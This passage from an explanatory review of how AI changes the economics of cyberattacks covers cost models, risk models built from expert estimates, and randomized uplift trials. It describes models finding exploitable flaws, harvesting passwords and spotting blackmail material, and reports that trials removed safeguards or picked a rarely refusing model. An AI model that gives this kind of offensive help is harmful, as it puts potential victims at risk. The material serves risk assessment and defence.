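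Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has developed this argument in several papers. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he points out that two billion internet users cannot each have a determined attacker, since even two million attackers would be outnumbered a thousand to one. He argues that if attacks really cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and people would ask why there is so little spam. Only a minority of attack types are what he calls scalable, meaning that doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. The rest need some effort for each target.

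That effort is wasted on targets that yield nothing, and attackers can't tell in advance which those are. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out when attacking everyone is still profitable. If a viable target brings a net gain of G and an attack costs C, the share of viable targets must exceed C/(G + C). If 1% are viable, the net gain must exceed 99 times the cost. Since G + C is the gross gain, this is the earlier rule with the share of viable targets in place of p.

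When attacking everyone is unprofitable, the criminal has to select targets, which is difficult. If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20, they must find a sign that is 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. Herley notes that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among people with the disease. An attacker with a weaker sign has to pursue only the few targets that are almost certain to be viable and leave most of the other viable ones alone. Herley shows that a tenfold fall in the density of viable targets can cut the number of victims found more than a thousandfold. He also uses this reasoning to explain why Nigerian scam emails are so far-fetched. They put off everyone but the most gullible, which saves the scammer from long conversations with people who will never pay.

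Then the attacker has to turn access into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to receive the money and send it on in a way that banks can't reverse. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. According to Herley, thieves are limited more by how many mules they can recruit than by how many passwords they can steal.

AI could plausibly help with both the effort per target and the choice of targets, since it can read a lot about each one. It is less obvious how it would help recruit mules. If $1,000 of the $5,000 in the invented example went on costs that AI cannot reduce, a 90% cut in the rest would bring the total down to $1,400 instead of $500. An attack would then be worthwhile only if the victim was worth at least $7,000, rather than $2,500. Herley wrote mainly about consumers, though. When a company pays a ransom in cryptocurrency, the attacker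 has much less need for mules, so for some crimes this obstacle had already shrunk before AI arrived.

### Firms that were too much trouble to attack

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply similar reasoning to "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, understaff security and patch slowly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Murphy and Stone infer that the people running many of these firms expect either no attack or little damage from one. They think this has mostly been a reasonable bet, because attacks needed skilled people at many steps and there were far fewer such people than vulnerable firms. Legitimate software jobs kept some skilled people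 out of crime, and the risk of arrest deterred others.

In their account, AI weakens all of these limits. An attacker can let AI control an attack while it runs, people without technical training can take part, and investigators lose clues such as reused code and the attacker's working hours. Firms that had relied on not being worth attacking would then face attacks even though their defences had not weakened.

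The survey supports only part of this argument. It shows that many firms are poorly defended, but not why attackers left them alone. AI removes the main obstacle if that was labour, but helps much less if these firms had little worth stealing or the thief could not turn it into money. Murphy and Stone's two main case studies don't settle the question either, because profit may not have driven the attacks. They attribute the 2017 theft of records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax to Chinese state actors. WannaCry, a ransomware worm attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses in the same year but collected only about $250,000. V in the rule is the attacker's gain, which, as with WannaCry, can be a tiny fraction of the victim's loss.

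Murphy and Stone consider the objection that attackers have held back for fear of provoking governments and might continue to do so. They reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people are able to attack, and that attackers can't predict the damage they will cause. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause widespread disruption. Another objection is that firms might sensibly wait until they are attacked before spending money on security. Murphy and Stone answer that security staff would be scarce after a wave of attacks, that modernising old systems can take years, and that customers would bear part of the harm. They doubt that AI-written patches will rescue these firms.

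If attacks become cheaper, existing criminals could attack more, or new ones could start. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), which models attacks on future mobile networks, distinguishes these effects. Each attacker has a cost of effort, a fixed cost of developing an attack and an expected cost of getting caught, and stays out if the earnings do not cover them. Halving the cost of effort doubles the earnings before fixed costs. Someone who would have earned $30,000 and faced $40,000 in fixed costs (invented figures) would now earn $60,000 and start attacking. In the same model, stronger defences never bring in new attackers and may drive some out. But they can make it more rewarding for the most capable attackers to invent a new way in, and AI could also lower the cost of doing so.

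### Attacks that are both wide and deep

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a slightly different formula, suited to a flaw that an attacker can use on many people:

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The cost of developing an exploit is largely fixed. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers concentrate on popular software. They also treat every victim alike. Ransomware encrypts everything and demands payment, although many victims have something on their computers that they would pay more to protect. Carlini and colleagues describe a choice between breadth and depth, and argue that language models could let criminals have both by lowering the cost of studying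 obscure programs and individual victims.

Carlini and colleagues tested the first possibility on 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 of these, including three with high-severity flaws. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw. That is at least nine cents per user of the affected extension, excluding the work of checking the 54 reports by hand or building an attack. The researchers judged that such an attack would probably not be profitable. The average reward for flaws of this type was $501, even when they affected companies with millions of users.

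They then looked for passwords in half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the extra cost would be worthwhile if a password were worth more than 40 cents. Another model detected from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use, but running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

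These results show that the work was technically possible in 2025, but the conclusions about profit depend on that year's prices. Carlini and colleagues expected those prices to fall. GPT-4o mini was already over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and it was better at finding the passwords. A model that makes mistakes can still be profitable, because if a tenth of attempts fail, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the income.

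### Measuring the price of an attack

If AI mainly works through C, it would help to measure C directly. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a "basket of cyber goods", modelled on the basket statisticians use to measure inflation. It would contain typical attacks whose cost researchers would re-estimate as models improve. Drawing on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service.

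For each kind, they used records of past incidents and interviews with experts to look for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, skill or effort. The next step is to test how much a model reduces the time, skill or effort those stages take. The tests measure how long the model takes compared with a person or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. The results feed into a "cost differential score" for the model. Concentrating on bottlenecks is sensible because making an easy stage easier hardly changes the total effort.

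Converting test results into costs is harder. Rodriguez and colleagues found that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones, and concluded that models of that generation mostly added speed and scale. Turning that result into a cost still requires an estimate of what a criminal would have paid for the same work.

As with inflation statistics, a fixed basket also fails to account for people switching to whatever gets cheaper. Suppose a basket holds two attacks that cost $5,000 each and AI cuts the cost of one to $500. The average falls by 45%, to $2,750, but an attacker who can use either now pays 90% less. Rodriguez and colleagues intend the basket to evolve, which would eventually capture such a switch. But after each revision, part of any change in the average would come from the new contents and not from AI.

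### Weak defences and AI in one formula

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives baseline insecurity and AI separate terms in one formula for the chance of a breach, q:

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI. The attacker's AI multiplies the strength of the attack by h. The defender spends d on AI, δ is how effective that spending is, and s is how much useful warning information the defender has. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the baseline odds of a breach by h and divides the result by 1 + δds.

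The "adversarial discount" in the title is a fall in δ. Attackers use their own AI against whatever the defender has installed, for instance by learning to evade a detection system, which makes each unit of defence less effective. Unlike amplification, which works against everyone, the discount matters only if the defender has invested in AI.

In an example with invented numbers, a weakly defended firm has a baseline risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Attackers' AI quadruples the odds, which raises the risk to 50%. The firm then buys enough AI of its own to divide the odds by four, which returns the risk to 20%. The attackers adapt until the firm's AI only halves the odds, and the risk rises to 33%. Before the firm responds, attackers' AI adds 30 percentage points to its risk, but the same quadrupling adds only about 3 points at a strongly defended firm, where the risk rises from 1% to just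 under 4%.

Bono derives an "arms race ratio", which is the increase in risk from one more unit of attacker AI divided by the reduction in risk from one more unit of defender AI. Defence has the advantage when the ratio is below 1. The ratio rises as the defender spends more, because there is more defence to erode. Bono also proves that, under certain conditions, the contest settles at the same point wherever it starts. One condition is a limit on how fast attackers can erode defences. If erosion is faster, there may be several possible outcomes.

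The main result concerns firms with many systems that an attacker could enter. Bono assumes that a firm divides its capacity to process warnings among these systems. The ratio then grows in proportion to the number of systems if warnings from one do not help protect the others, and does not depend on the number of systems if they help fully. If the ratio is 0.5 for one system, for example, it would be 5 for ten systems with no sharing of warnings, about 0.9 with half sharing and 0.5 with full sharing.

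Bono says that full sharing "completely" neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more systems to try, but this is true only of the ratio. Adding systems still makes a breach more likely. If ten systems each have a 20% risk of being breached and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is breached is 89%. The result also depends on treating all the systems as alike and the degree of sharing as given, with no cost for increasing it. If a firm's capacity to process warnings grows with the number of systems it has, sharing matters less.

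Bono argues that firms overspend on protecting themselves, because this partly pushes attackers towards others, and underspend on sharing warnings between organisations. He acknowledges that he has not derived this from a model with many defenders. A bigger limitation for measuring uplift is that q₀ is fixed, so the defender can buy AI but can't patch a server or close an account. The formula therefore separates weak defences from AI, but it can't compare the value of fixing weak defences with the value of countering AI. It also needs numbers from elsewhere, such as experts' estimates.

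### Do criminals already have something cheaper?

All these models assume that AI makes attacks cheaper. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped WannaCry, disputes this in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. He says criminals can already buy malware, phishing, spam, stolen access to company networks and even developers as services, and that nearly all of these cost less and are much more effective than using AI. He also argues that ransomware groups could have automated most of their manual work with ordinary scripts, but haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough.

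Hutchins supports this with a cost estimate. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or about $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says a criminal could hire several human operators for that.

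Cost per success is C/p, so his figure can be read as the value of the smallest victim worth attacking with that model. AI attacks could still make money, as plenty of companies are worth more than $42,000 to an extortionist, but the figure means AI may have been no cheaper than the attacker's next best tool. Suppose the attacker in the invented example could already rent a service that cut the cost from $5,000 to $1,000. With weak defences, 5,000 firms would be worth attacking before AI and 10,000 after, so AI would add 5,000 firms instead of 9,000.

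Hutchins's price comparison is out of date because AI prices fall quickly. A hundredfold drop, like the one Carlini and colleagues reported, would cut his range to $80 to $420, and the institute has since recorded newer models taking over a harder simulated network for far less than his estimate. His point about services holds up better. He has spent over a decade studying criminals' infrastructure from the inside, and a tool can be cheap in a test without giving criminals a reason to switch to it. But their suppliers might switch first. If malware sellers use AI to make their products cheaper, AI will have lowered the cost of attacks even for customers who don't use it themselves.

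Data on victims could help settle whether AI has become cheaper for attackers than hired help. If it has, attackers should start to pursue smaller victims, and the shift should follow falls in AI prices rather than just continue an older trend. Attackers would also turn to smaller victims if large firms improved their defences, so the shift would be stronger evidence if attacks on large firms were still succeeding as often as before.

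New entrants are harder to interpret. Murphy and Stone predict a wave of attackers with no criminal record or technical background, but rented services also let novices in, so investigators would need to know which tools the newcomers used. Attacks on obscure software would be stronger evidence of AI uplift. A service makes money by selling the same product to many customers, so it has little reason to cover a program with a few hundred users, while AI could make such a program worth targeting.

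Prices in criminal markets are another possible test. If AI is a better deal than the services Hutchins lists, their sellers should have to cut prices or lose customers. If prices and sales hold steady while AI keeps getting cheaper, he is probably right that most criminals have no use for it yet.

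## Risk models built from expert estimates

Economic models show how AI could increase attacks, but many of the numbers they need are missing. Victims rarely report failed attacks, and criminals publish little about how often they try. One way around this is to ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first systematic attempts, a project led by the organisation SaferAI. They estimate a year's losses from one type of attack as

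yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They estimate the four factors for attackers without useful AI, then again for attackers with AI of a given ability.

### From scenario to simulation

Murray and colleagues built nine models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method. In the simplest, an amateur tricks a firm into paying a false invoice. In the next five, criminals steal data with purchased passwords, sell stolen logins, flood websites with traffic, or hold small or large firms to ransom. In the last three, states sabotage a small or a large electricity utility, or steal weapons designs. The researchers left out attacks where they expected AI to make little difference, so the results don't measure what share of all attacks AI helps. They also didn't model a self-spreading worm like WannaCry, but GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled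 Computer Worms* does.

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated a baseline from incident statistics, past cases and expert review. Baseline attackers can use whatever the criminal market offers, including rented ransomware and published attack code, so the baseline is close to the "next best tools" in the definition of AI uplift. Most of the statistics date from before attackers widely used AI. If AI was already helping some of those attackers, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

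To calculate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues split the attack into MITRE ATT&CK tactics. They assume that the attacker must succeed at every tactic they include, so they multiply the tactics' probabilities of success, each conditional on success at the previous step.

The risk models use two benchmarks to measure AI's ability. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles with a hidden answer. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) uses 25 real open-source systems whose maintainers pay for reports of flaws. An expert looks at one benchmark task and estimates a factor in the risk model, such as the chance of initial access, assuming that attackers have an AI that can do that task and every easier one. Repeating this for harder tasks links benchmark scores to losses. Some of these links are weak. The researchers admit that neither benchmark fits lateral movement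 well, and they link ransom negotiations to Cybench partly because it includes cryptography puzzles.

Murray and colleagues collected the estimates with a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates to cover one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security professionals, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

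The last step is Monte Carlo simulation, which turns the ranges for the factors into a range for the yearly loss. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times shows which losses are likely. Because all the values in each repetition come from the same expert, a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied together instead of being offset by an optimist's low ones.

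### Ransomware against small firms

In the scenario with human estimates, criminal groups of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger operation. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the victim's data and then encrypt it. The victims have 75 to 250 employees.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of groups by starting from about 700 "affiliates", the groups and individuals who rent ransomware. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups and that 40% of those groups pursue firms of this size. They then assume that 40% of the groups pursuing such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

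The number of attempts is just as uncertain. The researchers estimated 150 a year from a group's working time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from a guess about how often a group must succeed to stay motivated. They settled on 200. The estimate of 350 is based on each *member* of a group carrying out three or four successful attacks a year, but some of the data behind it count successes per affiliate. If those affiliates were whole groups, the estimate would be nearer 35. Such an error changes the estimated losses a lot, but it mostly cancels out when an analyst divides losses with AI by losses without it.

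The chances of success at each step range from 50% for executing malicious code to 90% for collecting data. Multiplied together, they give an attack a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The paper rounds the total harm per attack to $0.8 million and gets a baseline of $102 million a year. Without rounding, the baseline would be $104 million.

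The with-AI columns below multiply the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way. Four steps keep their baseline values because the researchers did not ask about AI's effect on steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

| | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
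| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly loss | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

Murray and colleagues define two kinds of uplift as ratios:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI / baseline chance of success

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker at baseline)

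With the AI of late 2025, efficacy uplift in the table is about 1.6 and volume uplift is about 1.3. Harm per successful attack also rises by a factor of 1.1, so losses are 2.4 times the baseline. AI's attributable fraction is therefore about 58% of losses. With AI that saturates the benchmarks, losses are more than five times the baseline, and volume uplift slightly exceeds efficacy uplift.

The Monte Carlo simulation gives a much less precise answer. For the AI of late 2025, the most likely yearly loss is $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.75 billion. The $103 million is not comparable to the baseline of $102 million, so their closeness is not evidence that AI added nothing. The simulated losses have a long upper tail, and their most likely value is far below the product of the factors' most likely values. For their main results, Murray and colleagues compare the mean loss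 with AI to the mean baseline loss.

### Results across the nine scenarios

By that measure, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, where the simulated experts rated AI as already able to research victims and personalise emails. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top-tier states and ransomware against large firms. In the espionage scenario, both the number of attacks and their chance of success fell.

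Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for the falls. The simulated experts thought AI tools of the time could mislead or slow skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if AI helps. In an invented example, the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with a range of 1 to 40. The formula the researchers use for such quantities weights the most likely value four times as heavily as each extreme, so the mean is (1 + 40 + 40)/6, or 13.5. If a simulated expert says AI raises the most likely number to 11, with a range of 8 to 14, the mean falls to 11. The decline in espionage is therefore poor evidence that AI hinders elite spies.

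None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios. To compare them, the researchers calculated Shapley values on a logarithmic scale, where the ratios add instead of multiplying. This removes the interaction between factors that appears in dollar amounts. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would need more infrastructure and attract more police attention. AI also helped in different ways across scenarios. For data theft with purchased passwords, it increased the number of attacks but not their chance of success.

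According to the paper's summary, the MITRE tactics with the most uplift are Execution (running malicious code), Impact (encrypting or destroying data) and Initial Access. The detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. The pattern was inconsistent, and in some scenarios AI lowered the estimated chance of initial access, so the ranking is a weak guide to where to put defences.

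Target uplift has no formula, so Murray and colleagues looked for it by comparing attacks on small and large victims. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware, because more groups attacked small firms while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For electricity utilities, AI drew relatively more attackers to large targets, but successful attacks increased less on large targets than on small ones.

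### Where the experts disagreed

The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for the small-firm ransomware scenario, differing by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the harm per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total losses was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

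The human figure isn't necessarily better, because a minority of very high values pulls its mean above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. They argued over whether AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Some said that the hardest barrier was getting accepted as an affiliate, not technical skill, and noted that the ransomware operation LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work independently with old published code. Opinions also varied widely on whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

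Both groups made mistakes. One human expert gave a figure one third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI. In the small-firm scenario, for example, their most likely value for the chance that a victim pays falls from 34% with the AI of late 2025 to 30% with AI that saturates the benchmarks, although the second AI can by definition do everything the first can. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did, but this may only be because all five were personas of the same model.

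So eight of the nine risk models rely on one AI model's estimates about AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the results to compare risks and find disagreements. That is reasonable for factors within one scenario but riskier for comparisons between scenarios, because a difference in the width of the ranges can be mistaken for a difference in uplift.

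### Defences that stay the same

The models include weak defences, but only as part of the baseline. In the small-firm scenario, for instance, the chance of lateral movement is 65% because many small firms have no internal barriers between their systems. Because the attacker must succeed at every step, halving that chance would halve the losses. This would save $52 million a year without AI and $123 million with the AI of late 2025, another example of the interaction between AI and weak defences. The real savings would probably be smaller, since the model includes only one route to the victim's data and a blocked attacker could look for another.

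Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions to AI out of their risk models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, though they say the models could include them. The estimates therefore apply to a world in which only attackers gain AI. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, tells AI companies to weigh the benefits to defenders as well. Leaving out those benefits is a serious gap when the estimates are used to decide whether to release an AI model.

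The researchers also assume that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted access to the AI and makes full use of it. They don't account for whether a criminal would find AI worth the price.

### Current benchmark scores

The paper's "state of the art" level corresponds to scores of about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, both now out of date. According to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, each on the first attempt. The paper's saturated level now applies to every factor tied to Cybench.

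The evidence from BountyBench is less clear. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database covers only ten agents, and most of its cells are empty. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a specialised system that found 44 of the benchmark's 46 known flaws (96%), compared with a previous best of 20%. A finding counted as correct if it matched the known flaw in substance, so the score may not be comparable with the 12.5%. Taken at face value, the score would put AI at the ninth of the ten difficulty levels under Murray and colleagues' conversion rule. The table's saturated column is therefore a much better guide to late 2026 than its late 2025 column is.

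Saturation also means that the risk models can no longer reflect progress in AI capabilities. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same Cybench score, so they would get the same estimates for every factor tied to it. But AI models with equal scores can differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

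A reply to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the method, says that the method's main limitation is probably its dependence on two benchmarks, and that work is under way to add others, such as cyber ranges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that ranges full of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be saturated too, and recommends tests with active defenders. Such tests would also provide some of the evidence that the risk models lack about how defenders react.

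## Experiments that give some participants AI and others none

The risk models above relied on experts' guesses about how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success, but an experiment can measure it. Researchers recruit volunteers, give AI to a randomly chosen half, and set everyone the same attack on a practice network. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of efficacy uplift. Because the assignment is random, skilled people are equally likely to end up in either group, which removes the confounding that makes real attackers hard to compare.

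### What a trial measures

A result such as "18 percentage points" applies to particular people using a particular AI model on a particular task for a set time. Changing any of these can change the number.

The choice of control group has a large effect on the result. Real attackers have search engines, so researchers often let both groups search the web, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in. People in the control group may also open a chatbot at home or talk to someone in the AI group. All of this tends to shrink the measured difference. That is a flaw when measuring what AI as a whole adds, but it matters less when estimating what would change if one company withdrew its model, because attackers would still have AI in their search results.

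The participants are rarely much like criminals. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in fields including biology and cybersecurity. Most had recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Volunteers also have less to gain than criminals and don't risk arrest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance.

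The task has to be moderately difficult. If everyone can do it without AI, or nobody can do it even with AI, the trial will show no uplift, even if AI helps with other tasks. A trial can also miss uplift if the researchers record only finished attacks, because someone who completes nine steps out of ten then counts as a failure.

Researchers must also decide whether the model keeps its safeguards. If it does, the trial estimates how much the public product helps an attacker who doesn't bypass them. Researchers who want to estimate how much the model could help need to turn the safeguards off. Companies sometimes update models during a trial, so later participants get different help from earlier ones.

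### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial on lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants had eight hours, and half had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants with access used the models as chatbots, so they still had to carry out each step themselves.

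The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three end-to-end attack chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate among novices was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without. Among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, it was 5 points higher. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

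### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

A difference between the groups is usually called statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect. A small trial can easily miss this standard even when AI helps a lot, because a few unusually good or bad participants can change the result.

The chance that a trial will detect a real effect is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

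(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose that 30% of novices would finish the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The 30% is invented, but the 18-point rise is the one Aguirre and colleagues observed. The formula then gives 7.84 × 0.4596 / 0.0324, or about 111 people per group. The RAND trial had about 78 people in each half, and only some of them were novices.

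With 40 novices in each half, again an invented figure, the trial would have had only about a 39% chance of detecting the 18-point rise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, would run from a 3-point fall to a 39-point rise. AI might therefore do nothing for novices, or it might more than double their success rate.

Smaller effects require far larger trials, because halving the difference between the two groups' rates roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, the same size as the 5-point difference for technical participants, would take almost 1,400 people per group.

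Showing that novices gained *more* than technical participants is even harder. With 40 people in each of the four groups and the same baseline, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have a margin of error of about 29 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this limited evidence, though it fits other studies in which AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong performers.

The RAND trial was not unusually small. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, about half of what the 18-point example requires. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement from 111 to about 189 people per group. It also recommends reporting the size of an effect with its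 interval, not just whether the effect is significant.

The failures on the harder chains are more informative than the insignificant results on the easiest one. If none of 78 people with AI finished a chain, the true completion rate for people like them would probably be below 4%. So the chatbots of 2025 almost certainly did not let most novices complete a difficult attack in eight hours. But even a 1% success rate could mean many breaches if thousands of people tried.

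### Comparing only the people who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. This comparison could mislead even in a larger trial, because the people who finish with AI may not be comparable to those who finish without it.

In an invented example, three of ten novices without AI finish a task, in 2, 4 and 6 hours, an average of 4 hours. In a matching group of ten with AI, the three comparable novices finish in half the time (1, 2 and 3 hours), and two weaker novices also finish, in 7 hours each. The average among those who finish is again 4 hours, so AI seems to have saved no time, although it helped all five.

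The error can also go the other way. Suppose AI speeds nobody up, but its refusals frustrate the slowest of the three into giving up. The average falls from 4 hours to 3, so AI appears to make people faster even though it only stopped one of them from finishing. More novices finished the easiest chain with AI in the RAND trial, so the 2.2 may well be an underestimate, but we can't tell from the ratio alone.

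A better method is to keep everyone in the comparison and count how many have finished by each hour. In the first example, one novice in ten has finished after three hours without AI, compared with three in ten with it. After eight hours, three in ten have finished without AI and five in ten with it.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or motivation to continue, rather than helping them as much with every step. The same selection problem could exaggerate this pattern. If AI gets a weak novice past the first question, that person then struggles with the second, while an equally weak novice without AI never reaches it. Comparing only those who reached the second question would therefore make AI look less useful at that stage than it was.

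Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals made participants less efficient, so an attacker with a more compliant model might have gained more. But the trial can't show how many successes the refusals prevented, because the researchers did not assign refusals at random. Participants who had more requests refused may have got further into the attack, where their requests looked more dangerous.

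### How quickly a result ages

In April 2026 the same team at RAND gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. RAND reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators used plain prompts with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and otherwise did little except deal with frozen processes. In one case a model used progress that a different model had left on the same target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

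This was not an uplift trial, because it had no group without AI. But it suggests that a repeat of the earlier trial would give a very different result. A novice who can install Claude Code should now be able to finish the chains that almost nobody could finish in 2025. If the control group still failed, the uplift on those chains would rise from about zero to nearly 100 percentage points. Models have improved again since April. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had beaten the AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated network.

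The results of a biology trial have also become dated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice on points that models from 2026 were more likely to get right. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published lessons from running the biology trial, including that rigorous trials are too slow for companies' release schedules and should ideally run every six months; the RAND trial's results took longer than that to come out.

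### A trial with an AI agent

A more recent trial found a much larger effect with far fewer people. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which someone attacks a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, chosen partly because it seldom refused authorised work. The other person could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours and the same machine with a standard collection of hacking tools, so the group without AI had close to what a real tester would use without it.

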